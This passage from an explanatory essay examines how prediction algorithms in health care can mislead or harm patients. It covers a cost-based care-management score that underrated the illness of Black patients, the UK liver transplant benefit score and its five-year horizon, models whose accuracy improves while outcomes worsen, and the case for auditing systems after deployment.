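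The triage score addresses omitted payoffs better than a more accurate risk score would, because it includes them in the calculation. But Imai and colleagues built a method for evaluating decisions, not a score ready for judges to use, and they chose the utilities themselves to illustrate it. They say that real use would need careful work with policymakers to establish the right values. Their method can also give different utilities to different defendants, although they did not try this. Virginia could then count prison as a greater harm for a 20-year-old than for a 45-year-old, while keeping the prediction of reoffending as accurate as possible.

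## Records of health care algorithms in use

Hospitals, like courts, keep records of what happened to people after an algorithm scored them. Some of these scores determine who gets priority for scarce resources, such as a nurse's time or a donated liver. In those cases, supply determines the cutoff score, and the dispute is about how patients are ranked.

### Predicting costs instead of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the largest of these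 tools, using the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme. It referred the rest of the top 45% to their own doctors, who decided whether the programme would help. At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

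The software's developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, not illness. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, which makes it harder to reach a doctor or take time off work, and distrust and discrimination in medicine. Sick people who get less care have lower medical bills, so the software gives them lower scores.

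The software's score was calibrated for costs within each racial group but badly miscalibrated for illness. Even a perfect forecast of costs would not have solved this problem. Removing race as an input was not an option, because the software did not use it.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The result is not a forecast of what better software would do, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which software would have to predict, and never moved up a sick white patient from below the cut-off.

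### Training on a different target

A second experiment gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained three models in the same way, again without race, but gave each a different target. They used two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

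| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model on illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The retrained model also identified almost as much of the avoidable cost, so a hospital trying to prevent emergencies would have lost very little by using it, while one looking for the largest bills would have found about a quarter less than with the cost model. The developers' choice to predict total costs made some sense because these programmes exist partly to save money, but it served the payer's aim better than the patients'.

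The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested a target that combined health with costs, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training process. This result is strong evidence for changing the target, though it comes from a test on past records. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer were still working to include such improvements in a later version.

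Doctors' discretion had corrected much less. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked people at random from those with the same scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the people with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

These records show that software passed over sick people on a scale that no survey or laboratory experiment could match, but not which of those people would have wanted a nurse to call every week or what they would have hoped to gain from it. Someone with five illnesses may also benefit less from extra care than someone with two, although health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most. A better forecast of illness would not reveal this.

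### Dividing donated livers

The British score for allocating donated livers is designed to predict benefit. Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. Since March 2018, the transplant service has offered most livers from donors who died of brain death to named patients on a national list. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to centres. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the aims as more years of life from each donated liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

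For each patient, the program predicts survival with the liver on offer and survival without a transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the liver goes first to the patient with the highest score, as *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* explains. Like the triage score for bail decisions, this score does more than estimate risk.

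The score covers only the next five years, so it underestimates how much younger patients gain. Patient charities objected to this in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025).

| Patient | Survival without a transplant | Survival with a transplant | Gain over a lifetime | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 years | 33 years | 30 years | 2 years |
| Aged 60 | 1 year | 13 years | 12 years | 4 years |

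The younger patient would gain far more from the liver over a lifetime, but the older patient gets it because the score counts only the gain within five years. Patients who would live at least five years with a transplant all get the same credit for it, so their ranking depends entirely on how soon each would die without one. A young person who is very ill but likely to survive a few years without one can therefore wait a long time while patients likely to die sooner keep joining the list.

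A *Financial Times* investigation in November 2023 described the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis. She learned of the score by accident and then struggled to find out how it worked. According to *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, even her liver doctors lacked basic knowledge of it.

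Critics also questioned the scores of some cancer patients. In a letter to the *Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) argued that the algorithm produced implausible results and that its workings should be open to scrutiny. The scheme estimates survival separately for patients with and without cancer but ranks them on one list, so an error in one set of estimates can move that whole group up or down. For example, if the program overestimated cancer patients' survival without a transplant by a year, each of them would lose a year of estimated benefit and drop below patients who needed the liver no more.

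### Poor forecasts and disputed aims

The transplant service's main defence is that the scheme has worked. Before the scheme began, Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, used past records to compare three ways of ranking patients: by survival without a transplant, by survival after one, and by the difference between the two. They later found that deaths on the waiting list fell under the scheme and survival from the time of listing rose.

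Evidence from routine monitoring is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Afterwards, the share was 6% to 12%, depending on the period. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly. The pandemic disrupted some of these years, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the pandemic's effects from those of the score.

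The scheme also moved livers from younger to older patients and made death rates on the waiting list more equal across ages. A 60-year-old who is alive because of the scheme has good reason to support it. The score may save lives and also disadvantage the young.

The service has changed the forecasts twice. In October 2022, before the *Lancet* letter appeared, it updated the estimates behind the score. In May 2023 it stopped considering whether a patient without cancer was already in hospital, although this was a statistically significant predictor. Such changes can correct poor forecasts. If cancer patients have implausible scores because the program misjudges their survival, better estimates would serve the scheme's stated aims.

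Removing the five-year limit would require forecasts decades ahead, which would be much less certain. Even with perfect forecasts, people could disagree about whether the scheme should count total years, which favours the young, or urgent need, which often favours the old. In the example, a lifetime score would give the liver to the 30-year-old, who could have waited for another, and the 60-year-old would die within a year.

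Survival also doesn't measure how patients live while they wait. Primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease, is typically diagnosed in a patient's twenties or thirties, and some patients with it describe their time on the list as being "in limbo". The scheme partly allows for conditions that its main score handles badly by keeping a separate list for "variant syndromes". It randomly sends about one liver in ten to that list, which gives those patients a chance, but someone had to choose that proportion.

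A committee reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. According to the charity PSC Support's *NLOS: Our Response to the Review* (2025), the committee's draft recommended a score based on need that would include quality of life and would no longer count age as an unadjusted factor. The draft also proposed an appeals process, a tool for calculating scores, and a single system that would include cancer patients, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses. The charity welcomed these changes but agreed with the committee that nobody yet has a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation would come next.

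The transplant records can't show what each patient would have chosen. One patient received 34 named offers, but we can't tell from that number whether surgeons rejected the livers or the patient preferred to wait. A patient with constant itching might accept a shorter life in exchange for relief, while another might want every possible month, and a database of deaths and transplants doesn't record that difference.

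### When a harmful prediction looks accurate

Records can also mislead the people who check them, because a prediction may change what happens next. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts a poor outlook for them and they lose their radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it.

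Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and has always treated everyone. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival for patients with slow-growing tumours. Among those with fast-growing tumours, it raises the number who survive for six months from 20 to 40. A model trained on the old records predicts survival correctly, and the hospital now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%.

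| Tumour | Predicted chance of surviving six months | Survivors when everyone had treatment | Survivors when the hospital used the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths, but the model's accuracy figures improve, so an auditor who looked only at those figures would approve of the change. Predicting that every patient given more than a 50% chance of survival would live, and every patient given less would die, was right for 120 of the 200 patients before the policy and is right for 140 now. The chance that the model ranks a survivor above a non-survivor, counting ties as half, rises from 60% to 71%.

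A calibration check would show a problem at first, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. The usual response is to retrain the model on recent records. It would then predict 20%, which would be correct under the new policy, and the hospital would keep withholding the treatment. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* warns that building a prediction's own effects into the model can make it accurate and still lead to bad outcomes.

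A useful model can appear to get worse when doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model identifies 100 patients with a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 100 with a 10% risk. Doctors give the first group a drug that halves their risk, which prevents 15 heart attacks. The two groups' risks are now closer together, so the model's ranking accuracy falls from 66% to 56%. A hospital that withdrew the model because of this drop would no longer prevent those heart attacks.

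van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result for two groups of patients who all had the same treatment before. If a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, then either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to the outcome. Good calibration in both periods is therefore a sign that the model did nothing useful. Their evidence is mathematical and comes from simulations, so it shows that the harm can occur under realistic conditions but not how often it does. They do mention real scores for small cell lung cancer that doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

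### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, think that problems like these are typical of a whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and then base decisions about them on the predictions. Developers sell such systems as accurate, fair and efficient. The researchers describe seven recurring flaws that they consider hard to fix with better technology. The flaws include a target that is a poor proxy for what people care about, accurate predictions that don't lead to good decisions, and decisions that are hard to contest. They conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can justify how it avoids the flaws. They also list 27 questions for critics and developers to ask.

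In a later version, for which they reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents, Wang and colleagues argue that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms". This criticism is useful because it doesn't depend on rejecting the developer's aims. Software that a hospital buys to find its sickest patients fails at that purpose if it lists the most expensive ones instead.

One reply to these criticisms is that the people these systems replace or advise have the same faults. Doctors hardly corrected the racial gap in the care programme, and most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied predicted misconduct worse than a simple score did. Human decisions are also hard to contest when nobody records the reasons for them. On this view, a critic has to show that a system is worse than what came before it, and the liver score may well have been an improvement.

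The reply is right about the comparison but doesn't fully answer the critique, because one developer's choice of target affects far more people than a biased doctor does. A doctor can also usually give some explanation for a decision, whereas Meredith's doctors could not explain the liver score. But a program's faults can be easier to correct once someone finds them. Changing one target removed most of the measured bias in the manufacturer's tests, and no training course for doctors could be expected to work so quickly.

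It is reasonable to require developers to justify a new system before anyone uses it. This rule works less well for a system already in use, since withdrawing the liver score would also prevent some patients from getting transplants. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) offers a more practical standard, evaluating the introduction of a system as an intervention instead of studying only its predictions.

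### Audits after deployment

An audit can start by checking whether the predicted outcome is an appropriate stand-in for patients' health or needs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes this check and uses the cost software as its example of a bad stand-in. The check takes little effort and would have caught that problem early, but it relies on the auditor's judgement. According to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024), there was still no agreed numerical method for routinely checking whether systems in use produce biased results. Such checks are widely needed. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), an American health insurer reported using algorithms in almost every part of its business.

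Checking predictions against later outcomes is not enough, as the radiotherapy example shows. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European regulators for planning to monitor medical AI mainly by its predictive performance. An auditor also needs to know which patients' treatment changed and whether they did better as a result. The best test is a randomised trial like the one in Wisconsin, but with the model randomly assigned to doctors or clinics rather than to cases. Researchers could also ask patients beforehand what they wanted, which none of these records contain.

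Someone must also have the power to act on an audit. The transplant service has published years of detailed monitoring of its liver scheme, yet PSC Support complained in September 2025 that changes agreed more than five years earlier were still not in place.
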